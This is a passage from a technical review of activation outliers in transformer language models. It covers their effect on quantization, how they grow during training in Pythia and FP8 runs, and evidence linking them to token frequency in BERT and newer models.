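BLOOM seems to have outliers, but of a different kind from OPT's. According to *Outlier Suppression+* (2023), a method for quantizing such models, BLOOM's outliers differ from token to token, whereas OPT's are about equally large at every token. *GLM-130B* (2022), which introduces a Chinese and English model of that name, reports that 30% of the model's channels may contain outliers, too many for keeping them at 16 bits to be a solution. The paper adds that OPT-175B and BLOOM-176B have only a few outlier channels, but it cites the 2022 study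 for this, and that study's outlier counts include neither model.

Ahmadian and colleagues suspect that number format explains the different results for OPT and BLOOM. Meta trained OPT in fp16, and BigScience trained BLOOM in bf16, a 16-bit format that covers a much wider range of magnitudes with fewer digits. The results from Ahmadian and colleagues' own variants fit this explanation, but comparing OPT with BLOOM cannot confirm it because the two models also differ in design, training text, hardware and optimization settings.

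BLOOM is hard to quantize by some methods. When other researchers quantized only the weights, to 4 bits, BLOOM-176B's accuracy on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, fell by 29.5 percentage points, compared with 8.6 points for Cohere's 52-billion-parameter model. Outlier features cannot be the direct cause, because that method does not quantize the activations.

Newer models mostly resemble BLOOM. *Outliers and Calibration Sets have Diminishing Effect on Quantization of Modern LLMs* (2024) repeated the 8-bit test that OPT had failed. Outliers hurt performance only in OPT-6.7B. The 35-billion-parameter Command-R was almost unaffected. It comes from Cohere, so it may share some of the training choices that kept outliers small in the company's earlier models.

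### Models of 2025 and 2026

Apart from arb8020, who found no jump in Qwen3, researchers have rarely applied the original coverage rule to recent models. Measurements of the largest activation are more common, and the broadest set comes from Chen and colleagues. The table shows the peaks that they list for five families, along with the ratio of each peak to the median at the same token:

| Family | Parameters | Peak activation | Peak divided by median |
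|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5B, 7B, 32B | 7,968; 13,248; 22,144 | 573; 2,650; 2,569 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7B, 8B, 32B | 14,208; 17,664; 35,328 | 3,391; 5,625; 2,849 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.8B, 9B, 27B | 122; 956; 167 | 55; 280; 742 |
| Gemma 2 | 2B, 9B, 27B | 2,992; 1,656; 157,696 | 59; 1,104; 1,293 |
| Gemma 3 | 4B, 27B | 245,760; 696,320 | 2,841; 22,318 |

Absolute peaks usually rise with size within a family. The drop at Qwen3.5-27B comes from the layer Chen and colleagues chose for this list; the model's overall peak is about 1,850. Gemma 2 is a real exception, because its 9-billion-parameter model has a lower peak than its 2-billion-parameter model. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) also found that magnitudes increase with size in Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3.

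The ratios are less regular. Between Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B the peak grows by two thirds, but the ratio hardly changes because the ordinary activations grow as well. In Qwen3 the ratio is highest for the middle-sized model. In Qwen2.5 the ratio more than quadruples between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, which would fit a threshold near 6.7 billion. But Qwen3-1.7B, about as small as the smallest Qwen2.5 model in the table, already has a higher ratio than Qwen2.5-7B.

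These ratios are approximate. Chen and colleagues count Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3.5-27B among the models that pass the massive-activation rule, which requires a ratio above 1,000, but their published figures give ratios of 59 and 742. In some rows, the peak and the median may come from different tokens or layers. The broad pattern still agrees with their test of 8-bit rounding. Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has the lowest ratio, had the smallest rounding error of the eight models tested. Qwen3.5-9B had a much larger error, even though its absolute peak is low compared with other families.

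Peaks differ far more between families than within them. At 27 billion parameters, the overall peak is 696,320 in Gemma 3, nearly 400 times the peak of about 1,850 in Qwen3.5. Peaks rose with each generation of Gemma, but in Qwen they rose from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 and then fell sharply in Qwen3.5, so newer models do not consistently have higher or lower peaks.

Two studies disagree about Meta's Llama-3-8B. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports a maximum activation of only 30 to 40 in that model and in OLMo-1124-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI. Sun and colleagues found massive activations in Llama-3-8B and in every other model they checked, the smallest being Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters. The method in *Model Internal Sleuthing* seems sound in general, because its maximum of about 8,000 for Qwen2.5-1.5B matches the 7,968 in the table. The results may differ because the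 two teams looked at different tokens, since massive activations often occur only at the first token. Until someone resolves the disagreement, the low figure for OLMo is uncertain too.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Size is less clearly defined for a mixture-of-experts model, which replaces each feed-forward block with many smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for any one token.

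The largest activation in the Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model is 1,512, which is 23 times lower than in Qwen3-32B, an ordinary (dense) model with a similar total number of parameters. Chen and colleagues found a 14-fold difference between the 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model in Qwen3.5 and the dense 27-billion-parameter one. They suggest that routing tokens to different experts keeps peaks low, but caution that two pairs are not enough to show this. The ratio of peak to median is similar in the two Qwen3 models, about 2,616 in the mixture-of-experts model and 2,849 in the dense one, so most of the 23-fold difference comes from the first model having smaller activations in general.

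In mixture-of-experts models, the extreme values known as massive activations come from very few experts. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, traced those in Qwen3-30B-A3B to three of its 6,144 experts, one in each of three early layers. Removing those three experts eliminated the massive activations and raised perplexity from 8.70 to 59.86, while removing randomly chosen experts raised it only to 8.71.

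Su and colleagues found such experts in every model they examined, but the experts' outputs are not consistently larger in larger models. The largest output is 5,600 in Mixtral-8x7B, 1,424 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 744 in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 616 in DeepSeek-R1, which is by far the biggest of the four models. These are outputs of single experts before the model adds them to the hidden state, so they are not directly comparable with the peaks in the table above.

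### What else changes with size

Developers seldom release a family in which only the number of parameters differs. In Gemma 2, for example, the peak rises 95-fold between 9 and 27 billion parameters, but the models were also trained differently. Google trained the largest from scratch on 13 trillion tokens, and trained the two smaller ones on 8 and 2 trillion tokens to imitate a larger model's predictions. The apparent threshold could come from the size, the amount of text or the training method, and more careful measurements of the finished models would not show which.

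Some other factors affect the peak about as much as size does within a family. Ling-mini, a mixture-of-experts model released at several stages of training, had a peak of 7,648 after 5 trillion tokens and 34% higher, at 10,240, after 20 trillion. Instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, lowered the overall peak of Qwen2.5-32B from 30,848 to 22,144 but left the 1.5-billion-parameter model's peak unchanged. All the Gemma 3 models in the table have had instruction tuning and none of the Gemma 2 models have, so differences between the two generations may partly reflect the tuning.

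Very small networks can also develop extreme values if training continues long enough. Fahradyan and colleagues trained a small GPT on Shakespeare, without weight decay and well past the point where its accuracy levelled off. The model's massive activations reached about 6,000, close to the peak in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

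## Following outliers from checkpoint to checkpoint

Another way to study outliers is to measure one model repeatedly while it trains, which keeps its size, design and training text the same across measurements. Other things still change during a run, such as the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters and usually falls toward the end. A series of checkpoints can therefore show when outliers grow, but it can't isolate the cause.

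### LayerNorm weights in a small BERT

In 2021, Kovaleva and colleagues tried following outliers through training. They knew of no public checkpoints from BERT's training, so they trained their own BERT-medium, with 8 layers and 512 channels, on a collection of books. They saved the model every 2,000 steps and recorded the weights and offsets of each layer's final LayerNorm.

The channels' weights and offsets stayed near their starting values for about 50,000 steps. They then began to spread apart, at roughly the same time as the training loss and perplexity began to fall. By the end of training, one channel, number 417, had both a weight and an offset more than three standard deviations from the average. Google's published BERT-medium has two such channels.

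The timing is only weak evidence that outliers help a model learn, because most of a model's parameters change once it starts learning. The team left the question of cause open. The 50,000-step figure probably doesn't apply to other models. Loss normally starts falling almost at once, so this run seems to have had a long plateau, perhaps because the team trained on two consumer graphics cards and had to use small batches of text.

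The experiment also tracked weights instead of activations, which is a reasonable substitute in BERT, where LayerNorm comes after each block. In GPT-style models, LayerNorm comes before each block, and the channels with the largest activations can have unusually small LayerNorm weights, so a search for large weights can miss them. McClendon and colleagues trained a GPT-style model with 51 million parameters and found that the LayerNorm weight on its largest outlier channel fell from about 1.0 to 0.69 during training, while the weight on a typical channel ended at about 1.25.

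### Early peaks and slow climbs in Pythia

The Pythia models allow a more direct test, because EleutherAI released 154 checkpoints for each of the nine sizes. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues ran at least 37 checkpoints of each model, taken at regular intervals, on ten passages of text and tracked the ratio of the largest activation to the median in every layer.

No layer had a spike at the start, when the weights were still random, so massive activations develop during training. In the first one to three layers and the last one or two, the ratio rose quickly, peaked within about 60,000 steps and then declined. In the middle layers, where the ratio was highest, it kept climbing until training ended, but more and more slowly, much like a logarithm. In the model with 1 billion parameters, for example, layers 1, 2, 3 and 16 peaked early, while layers 4 to 15 kept climbing. This difference between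 layers is clearest in models with 410 million parameters or more.

During training, that model's outliers fade in layer 2 but grow in layer 10, so measuring either layer alone would be misleading about the model as a whole.

The data are too coarse to show how suddenly the growth begins. The 37 checkpoints are spread over 143,000 steps, so neighbouring measurements are nearly 4,000 steps, or about 8 billion tokens, apart. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues write at one point that massive activations appear abruptly, but they acknowledge that more frequent checkpoints might reveal a more gradual onset.

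### A formula for both patterns

The team tried several formulas and chose one that can produce either an early peak or a slow climb:

$$f(t) = A\,e^{-\lambda x}\ln(x) + K, \qquad x = \gamma t + t_0$$

Here $t$ is the training step and $f$ is the ratio in one layer. The team fitted the five parameters $A$, $\lambda$, $\gamma$, $t_0$ and $K$ separately for each layer. The parameters $\gamma$ and $t_0$ convert training steps into a rescaled time $x$. The logarithm makes the ratio rise, and the exponential gradually cancels the rise, so the ratio eventually approaches $K$. The size of the rise depends on $A$.

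The curve turns where its slope is zero:

$$\frac{df}{dx} = A\,e^{-\lambda x}\left(\frac{1}{x} - \lambda \ln x\right) = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lambda\,x \ln x = 1$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.1, then $x \ln x$ has to equal 10, which makes $x$ about 5.7. Subtracting $t_0$ and dividing by $\gamma$ converts this to a training step. With invented values of $t_0 = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.0001$, the peak comes near step 47,000. If $\gamma$ is 0.00003 instead, the peak comes near step 158,000, after Pythia's training has ended, so the measurements would show only a climb. Two layers with the same $\lambda$ can therefore seem to behave differently, with one rising and then falling during training while the other only rises.

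The formula fits well. Its average $R^2$ over all 188 layers is 0.984, where 1 would be a perfect match. The lowest average for any one model is 0.931, for Pythia-14M.

But a good fit doesn't explain what produces this shape. A formula with five adjustable parameters can fit many smooth curves with a single bend, and Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues chose this one after looking at the data. They also calculated each $R^2$ on the same points they used to fit the curve, so the values don't measure how well the formula forecasts later training. They call the theoretical reason for the shape an open question.

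The fitting procedure also allowed only positive $\lambda$, which guarantees that the formula has a turning point. The formula therefore implies that the values in the middle layers would eventually peak and then decline, but this prediction follows from the choice of formula, and the Pythia runs are too short to test it.

The team then tried to predict the five parameters from features of a model's design, such as its width, its number of attention heads and the position of the layer. They trained standard machine-learning models on 80% of the layers and tested them on the rest. The best $R^2$ was 0.85 for $K$, the long-run level, and 0.66 for $\lambda$. It was only 0.06 for $\gamma$, which has a particularly strong influence on when the peak comes. Design thus helped predict how high the ratio ends up but was almost no help in predicting how fast a layer gets there. Even the higher scores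 may overstate how well the method predicts, because the samples were layers and not whole models. If layers from one model were in both the training set and the test set, the test was easier than predicting the behaviour of a new model.

### Which channels become outliers

The Pythia-410M runs with different random seeds showed that chance largely determines which channels become outliers. In their 51-million-parameter model, McClendon and colleagues found that the largest channel was 207 with one seed and 263 with another, although channel 399 was among the top three in both. The number of dominant channels, the layer where they first appear and the token on which they occur also varied. Kovaleva and colleagues also noticed that two published copies of BERT-base, one from Google and one from the software company Hugging Face, have outliers in different channels and with different signs.

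Within a single run, it is settled early which channels will be largest. McClendon and colleagues ranked the channels of Pythia-410M by activation size at the attention sink, a token (usually the first) that receives much attention although it carries little content. The three channels that ranked highest at the end of training, at step 143,000, had held the top three ranks since about step 4,000. In the 51-million-parameter model, the largest channel was first 221, then 308, and finally 207, which stayed largest from about step 5,000 of 40,000. The team saved this model's activations every 50 steps, so the timing of its changes is known much more precisely than for Pythia.

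Channels that were large early in training did not always stay large. The fourth-largest channel in Pythia-410M later collapsed, and the overall ranking of channels at step 8,000 correlated only moderately with the final ranking (about 0.5 to 0.7). McClendon and colleagues could not find what distinguishes the channels that last from those that collapse.

They also distinguished two ways an outlier can stand out. Separation is the ratio of its size to that of the median channel. Isolation measures the gap between the leading group and the channels below it. To calculate isolation, they sorted the 15 largest channels by size, divided each by the next one down, and took the largest result. If the sizes are 100, 90, 80, 5 and 4, for example, the isolation is 80/5, or 16. A model can have high separation but low isolation if its channel sizes shrink gradually from very large to ordinary.

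In Pythia-410M, separation had largely settled by about step 10,000, but isolation started near 1, reached about 17 at the end of training and was still rising. Between steps 16,000 and 143,000, the top three channels' share of the squared length of the sink token's hidden state grew from 55% to 99%. Those three channels grew and then declined slightly, while the middle-ranked ones shrank at various times. The top three gained about 2.9 times as much as the others lost, so the total squared length increased.

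Kovaleva and colleagues suggested that the distance between outliers and other channels might indicate when training is complete. The Pythia results suggest this would be difficult, because separation settled when the run was only 7% complete and isolation never settled.

### How the ratio can rise while the outlier shrinks

Another drawback of the max-to-median ratio in studies of training is that the median changes too. In layer 5 of the 51-million-parameter model, the ratio rose throughout training, to about 400, even though the outlier itself peaked near step 20,000 and then shrank. The ratio kept rising because the median fell faster.

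An invented example shows how this works and why it matters for quantization:

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier | 100 | 80 |
| Median activation | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Ratio | 200 | 400 |
| Step between 8-bit values | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Median activation after rounding | 0.79 | 0 |

The outlier is 20% smaller at the later checkpoint, but its ratio to a typical activation has doubled. The 8-bit step is the outlier divided by 127, so it is also smaller, but typical activations have shrunk even more and now round to zero. The later checkpoint is therefore harder to quantize, though its largest values are less likely to exceed the range of a number format.

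McClendon and colleagues fitted the five-parameter formula to this layer with an $R^2$ of 0.999, even though the ratio and the outlier moved in opposite directions for half of the run. The formula's parameters describe the combined effect of two changing quantities, so a peak in the formula may not coincide with a peak in the outlier.

Other channels also grew and then shrank in absolute size, as the outliers did. All 98 sizeable channels in layer 2 followed this pattern, as did 382 of 398 in layer 5. Larger channels tended to peak later, although the run was too short to show when those still growing at step 40,000 would peak. Based on further experiments, the team attributes the general decline in activation size to weight decay.

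### Outliers during low-precision training

Developers sometimes train models with 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers to save computation. Outliers can ruin such a run, so these developers have a practical reason to track outliers during training.

In *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models in a 4-bit format that gives each small block of numbers its own scale. They compared Qwen3-1.7B, a standard transformer, with GLA-1.3B, which uses a simpler form of attention without softmax. Between steps 400 and 5,400, large activations appeared in one channel and then another. By step 15,000, they had settled into a small, fixed set that the team calls hot channels.

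The switch happened somewhere between those checkpoints, which is between roughly 22 and 60 billion tokens at about 4 million tokens per step. The team's run of GLA-1.3B ended at 60 billion tokens, so "late in training" here means late in a fairly short run.

The largest activations also became steadier, starting high and volatile and later levelling off or declining. The gap between the largest and the third-largest channel narrowed. This is consistent with the growing isolation in Pythia-410M, because a few leading channels can become closer in magnitude while the gap between them and the rest grows.

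The team used this stability in a training method that picks out about 9% of the channels and corrects their rounding errors. In GLA-1.3B, it reduced the gap in final loss between 4-bit and 16-bit training from 0.94% to 0.59%. The result is consistent with hot channels staying in place, but the method corrects so many channels that it could probably still work if some hot channels moved.

### Outliers after 200 billion tokens

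Outliers emerged much later in an 8-bit training run. In *Scaling FP8 Training to Trillion-Token LLMs*, Fishman, Chmiel and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the Llama 2 design in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. Training was stable at first, but the loss diverged after about 200 billion tokens. The longest earlier FP8 runs had stopped at about 100 billion, too early for this divergence to appear.

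The team compared the largest activations in each layer over 128 training steps at the beginning of the run and again after 200 billion tokens. The maximum values were steady at the beginning, but in the later sample very large values appeared in only some steps. Irregular outliers are especially harmful with delayed scaling, a common method that chooses the scale for each step from the values in previous steps. If the recent maximum was 50 and the next value is 500, the scale is too small by a factor of ten and the value overflows.

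Fishman and colleagues traced the problem to SwiGLU, a function in the feed-forward blocks of Llama and many other recent models. Each SwiGLU unit has two weight vectors, $\mathbf{w}_1$ and $\mathbf{w}_2$, and computes

$$\mathrm{SwiGLU}(\mathbf{x}) = (\mathbf{x}^\top\mathbf{w}_1)\,(\mathbf{x}^\top\mathbf{w}_2)\,\sigma(\mathbf{x}^\top\mathbf{w}_2)$$

where $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If the two vectors are unrelated, a large value of one product will often meet a small value of the other. If they are identical, the output is roughly the square of a single product. An input that gives 10 then produces an output of about 100, and one that gives 20 produces about 400.

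In a unit that generated outliers, the correlation between the two vectors was low until about 125 billion tokens and then rose sharply by 210 billion, and the vectors also grew longer. These changes coincided closely with the failure of the 8-bit run. When the team kept only the SwiGLU outputs at 16 bits and left the other linear layers in FP8, training remained stable up to 2 trillion tokens, which further supports the diagnosis.

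The team also offers a proof that weight decay must eventually make the vectors equal or opposite if the inputs are large enough. The proof reduces the conditions at the end of training to $\mathbf{w}_1 = \mathbf{A}\mathbf{w}_2$ and $\mathbf{w}_2 = \mathbf{A}\mathbf{w}_1$, where $\mathbf{A}$ is a symmetric matrix. These equations alone do not force the vectors to align, because they also hold when $\mathbf{A}$ swaps two perpendicular vectors of equal length. The measured correlation is therefore better evidence than the proof. Similarly, Dong and colleagues found that alignment rose steadily during their much shorter runs.

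Unlike Pythia's outliers, these late ones occur inside the feed-forward block, before its last matrix multiplication returns the result to the hidden state. Pythia has no SwiGLU units, so its early outliers must have another source. The 200-billion-token figure applies only to this kind of outlier in networks with SwiGLU units.

Large outliers can appear sooner, even in networks with similar units. In *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale*, Hernández-Cano, Schlag and colleagues (2025) tracked kurtosis in two 1.5-billion-parameter models over 100 billion tokens. One used a Llama-style design with gated units like SwiGLU, and the other a new design meant to prevent outliers. Some activations in the Llama-style model had a kurtosis orders of magnitude higher, within half the time that Fishman and colleagues reported.

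Hernández-Cano and colleagues also doubt that SwiGLU is the whole explanation. They trained their new design on 420 billion tokens with a different function, whose output grows quadratically from the start without two vectors having to align. Kurtosis stayed far below the Llama-style model's, and training remained smooth, so quadratic growth alone is not enough to cause the problem. Alignment could still be harmful in an ordinary Llama model, because the new design also changes the normalization and the attention blocks.

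### Why a failed run is a poor clock

The outliers that make low-precision training fail can start growing long before the loss diverges. In one failed run by Hernández-Cano and colleagues, the kurtosis of the attention inputs (the queries, keys and values) began to grow faster than usual at about 3 billion tokens. The size of the gradients began to spike at about 12 billion tokens, and the loss clearly diverged at about 15 billion.

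*Apertus* (2025) reports an even longer delay in training an open multilingual model family. The team switched the 8-billion-parameter model to FP8 after about 8 trillion tokens, which made training 26% faster and raised the loss by only about 0.01. Training then seemed stable for 300 billion tokens before the loss rose more substantially, and the team returned to the earlier format. The paper gives no outlier measurements for this period. The model had already trained on trillions of tokens before the switch, so the delay more plausibly reflects how long errors took to build up than how long outliers took to form.

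The learning-rate schedule can also determine when training diverges. One design that Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested completed the main part of training and diverged only after the learning rate began to fall, at about 42 billion tokens. Kurtosis grew most in the later layers. Dong and colleagues also found that outliers tend to accumulate toward the end of the network, particularly in the last four layers. In Pythia, however, the last one or two layers have some of the lowest ratios, so the location of the largest outliers seems to depend on the model's design or on the measure used.

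### Steps, tokens and different starting dates

The studies agree that training creates outliers and that the leading channels can change early on before they become fixed. They give very different dates, partly because they date different events:

| Event | Model | Training step | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest channel stops changing | 51M GPT-style model | about 5,000 | 0.25 billion |
| Largest channel reaches its maximum size (layer 5) | 51M GPT-style model | about 20,000 | 1 billion |
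| Top three channels become fixed | Pythia-410M | about 4,000 | 8 billion |
| Ratio to the median largely settles | Pythia-410M | about 10,000 | 21 billion |
| Hot channels become fixed | 4-bit training runs | 5,400 to 15,000 | 22 to 60 billion |
| SwiGLU vectors align | Llama 2 design, 7B | not given | 125 to 210 billion |
| Gap below the top channels stops growing | Pythia-410M | not by 143,000 | more than 300 billion |

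Comparisons between models depend heavily on whether training is measured in steps or tokens. The leading channels became fixed at nearly the same step in Pythia-410M and the 51-million-parameter model, but Pythia-410M had by then been trained on about 34 times as many tokens, because each of its steps covers more. The number of updates might matter more than the amount of text, but this is weak evidence because it comes from only two models, which also differ in size and learning rate.

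Even within Pythia, two studies disagree about when the ratio stops rising. McClendon and colleagues found that it had largely settled by step 10,000 in the 410-million-parameter model, whereas Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues found that it kept rising until the end of training in the middle layers of models this large. Logarithmic growth is slow enough that it may look settled on one plot and not on another. The two teams also used different medians, the first over the sink token alone and the second over a whole passage, which consists mostly of ordinary tokens.

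The changes during training also make it harder to compare models of different sizes. After 2 billion tokens, the channels of the 51-million-parameter model varied continuously in size, with no clear gap below the largest ones. The fully trained Pythia models have a few channels far larger than the rest. Model size may not explain this difference, because Pythia-410M also had no such gap early in its training.

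## Token frequency as a driver of outliers

One possible cause of outliers is that a few tokens are far more common in the training text than the rest. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that the ten most common tokens in English Wikipedia make up 23% to 25% of the text, and the next 90 another 16% to 20%. This is close to Zipf's law, under which the $k$th most common word has a frequency proportional to $1/k$. Under that law, these shares would be 26% and 20% for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

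### Why skewed counts could make a channel large

A model chooses its next token by comparing its final hidden state $\mathbf{c}$ with a vector of weights $\mathbf{u}_t$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary. These vectors form the unembedding matrix. The result for each token is a score called a logit:

$$\mathrm{logit}_t = \sum_{j=1}^{d} c_j\,u_{t,j}$$

A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If one token's logit is 10 higher than another's, its probability is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as high. Under Zipf's law, the most common token is that many times as frequent as the one ranked 22,000th.

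When the context gives few clues, a common token is the best guess, so a built-in preference for common tokens improves a model's predictions. A model could create this preference by holding one channel at 50 in every context, with a weight in that channel of 0.1 for "the" and −0.1 for a rare token. The channel would then add 5 to the logit for "the" and subtract 5 from the logit for the rare token.

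A preference for frequent tokens doesn't have to depend on a single channel. A hundred channels held at 5, each with a weight of 0.01, would add 5 to the logit for "the", and none of them would be an outlier. Skewed token counts can explain why part of the hidden state stays constant, but not why that part is concentrated in a few channels. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) found that in BERT and GPT-2, a constant LayerNorm offset near the output raises the probability of frequent words, and that word frequency corresponds to a direction in the output embedding space.

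An earlier theory has the same gap. *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2019) studied models that use one matrix for both the input embeddings and the output weights. Each training example pushes the correct token's vector toward the current hidden state and all the others away from it. A rare token is almost never correct, so training pushes its vector away from nearly every hidden state. Rare tokens all receive almost the same pushes, so their vectors end up together in a narrow cone.

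The cone can point in any direction, so no single channel has to be large. Rare tokens also can't be the only reason vectors crowd into a cone. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) found that hidden states point in similar directions even in models that read characters or bytes, and in most of the speech and image transformers it tested.

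### Outlier channels in BERT and RoBERTa

*Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, by Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), makes the most direct claim about outliers. Like Kovaleva and colleagues, they looked for channels with unusually large LayerNorm parameters across layers. They also required that disabling the channel be at least five times as damaging to accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence implies or contradicts another.

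BERT-base and RoBERTa-base each had two such channels. The team disabled them by setting their LayerNorm weights and offsets to zero in all 12 layers, which changed 48 of BERT's 110 million parameters.

| MNLI accuracy | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 84.5% | 87.6% |
| Without the less damaging channel (308 in BERT, 77 in RoBERTa) | 81.4% | 85.5% |
| Without the more damaging channel (381 in BERT, 588 in RoBERTa) | 73.2% | 59.4% |
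| Without both | 58.4% | 44.9% |

Disabling two random channels in BERT after fine-tuning, the additional training that prepares a model for a task, left accuracy at 84.5%. Kovaleva and colleagues had found that a model recovers fully if the channels are disabled before fine-tuning, so it can learn to do without them.

To test the link with frequency, Puccetti and colleagues ran Wikipedia text through BERT-base. They correlated each token's magnitude in the two channels with how often that token occurs in a corpus similar to BERT's training data. The correlation was much higher than for random channels and peaked at about 0.5.

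In channel 381, the correlation with token frequency was strongest in the middle layers, and disabling the channel did the most harm in layers 4 to 6. In channel 308, the correlation was strongest in the early layers, but disabling the channel hurt the prediction of hidden words more in the final layers. RoBERTa also had one channel of each kind. If frequency explained why the model needs these channels, disabling either kind should do the most harm in the layers where its correlation with frequency is strongest.

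A correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation between tokens. Correlation also does not depend on a channel's average level. A channel that is 60.0 at rare tokens and 60.5 at common ones can correlate with frequency just as strongly as one that goes from 0 to 60. The result therefore shows which tokens have somewhat larger values, but does not explain why the channel is large.

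Because the team used raw counts, a few extremely common tokens probably dominate the result. Most of these are punctuation marks and words like "the". Besides being frequent, they carry little content, and attention treats them differently from other tokens. Many attention heads in BERT direct nearly every token's attention to punctuation or to special tokens, such as the separator that marks the end of a sentence or passage. In the team's example, this pattern vanished from layer 10 once they disabled the outlier channels. Across 1,500 passages, tokens with large values in those channels also tended to receive more attention, except in the first and last layers.

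*Understanding and Overcoming the Challenges of Efficient Transformer Quantization* (2021) explains this link differently. It proposes that a head attends to the separator when the text contains nothing useful to it, and that outliers help it do so. If so, the separator is linked to outliers because of its role, and its frequency may be irrelevant. Puccetti and colleagues found much the same correlation with frequency when they left out the special tokens, so the separator can't be the whole explanation. But frequency may not be the cause for full stops and "the" either, because these common tokens are also convenient places to direct unneeded attention.

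### Retraining BERT with altered counts

Puccetti and colleagues trained three copies of BERT-medium from the same starting weights to test whether the correlation was causal. The first copy's training data had a separator after every sentence. The second's had one only every 256 tokens, which made separators about ten times rarer. For the third, they kept the separators but replaced half the occurrences of common tokens with random rare ones.

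| Training text | MNLI accuracy, intact | Without the most damaging channel | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separator after each sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% (channel 378) | 12.7 |
| About a tenth as many separators | 79.2% | 47.4% (channel 378) | 31.8 |
| Half of common tokens replaced | 76.8% | 74.4% (channel 362) | 2.4 |

The third model depends far less on its outliers, which is the best evidence so far that frequency plays a causal role. The team concluded that token frequencies contribute to outliers and that the separator token is part of this effect.

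The separator result conflicts with this, however. Disabling the same channel did more than twice as much damage in the version with far fewer separators. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that this model had only one important outlier and so relied on it more heavily. That is possible, but each version was trained only once, so the difference could also be due to chance.

The third version has a more serious problem, because random replacements make text much harder to predict as well as less skewed. The team acknowledges that the outliers may matter less partly because the model is worse. Token frequencies were also still far from uniform, since halving the count of every common token leaves the ratios between them unchanged and "the" still dominates. The published comparison gives accuracies but not activation sizes, so the channels may have become less important without their activations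 shrinking.

Evidence from models trained on other kinds of data is mixed. Puccetti and colleagues found no outliers in a protein model or a speech model, which they attributed to vocabularies of only 30 to 40 tokens. But they found two in a Vision Transformer, which reads patches of an image and has no vocabulary of input tokens, so skewed token counts can't be necessary for every outlier. Disabling both outliers cut the model's accuracy from 92.5% to 84.9% on a task with 100 kinds of image, but hardly lowered it on an easier task with ten.

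### Outliers in the last layer of newer models

A built-in preference for common tokens should be easiest to find just before the output. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) examined the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model 50,000 Wikipedia passages and ranked all of that layer's activations by magnitude. They counted a channel as an outlier if its median activation was in the top 1%, so it had to be extreme for at least half of the passages.

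Every model had some outlier channels. The team then set those channels to zero only in the last layer and measured how often the model predicted the next token correctly.

| Model | Outlier channels | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, outliers zeroed | Different tokens predicted, intact | Different tokens predicted, outliers zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
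| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| StableLM-2-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 8,029 | 1,821 |

In the first five models, zeroing the outlier channels reduced accuracy and made predictions more varied. Zeroing the same number of random channels never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. With only the outlier channels kept, Pythia predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages and OLMo for 21,532.

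The team also compared how often Pythia predicted each token with how common the token is. Normally, a token ten times as common as another is predicted about 22 times as often. Without the outliers, it is predicted only about five or six times as often. The outliers push predictions toward common tokens, and the other channels have learned to offset this, so removing the outliers makes the model predict common tokens too rarely.

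### How the other channels counteract the preference

A logit is a sum over channels, so we can split it exactly into the part from the outliers and the part from everything else. In Pythia, the 36 outlier channels add about 5 to the logits of the tokens they boost, roughly as much as the other 5,084 channels combined.

The team found that the outliers don't shrink when the next word is rarer than "the". Even when Pythia correctly predicts "States", the outliers still add about 5 to the logit for "the", which multiplies its odds by about 150. Pythia predicts "States" because the other channels raise that word's logit by even more. The outliers work like a fixed bonus for common tokens, which the rest of the hidden state has to overcome.

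The same explanation fits the other four models in which zeroing had the expected effect. In OPT and Gemma, the outliers' contributions almost cancel out. These are also the only two of the eight models that use the same matrix for input embeddings and output weights, which may be a coincidence. StableLM differs from all of these because zeroing its outliers makes its predictions much less varied.

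The OPT result limits what this mechanism can explain. Outliers most clearly ruin 8-bit arithmetic in the OPT family, yet the last-layer outliers of OPT-13B barely favour common tokens.

### Which parameters produce the outliers, and when

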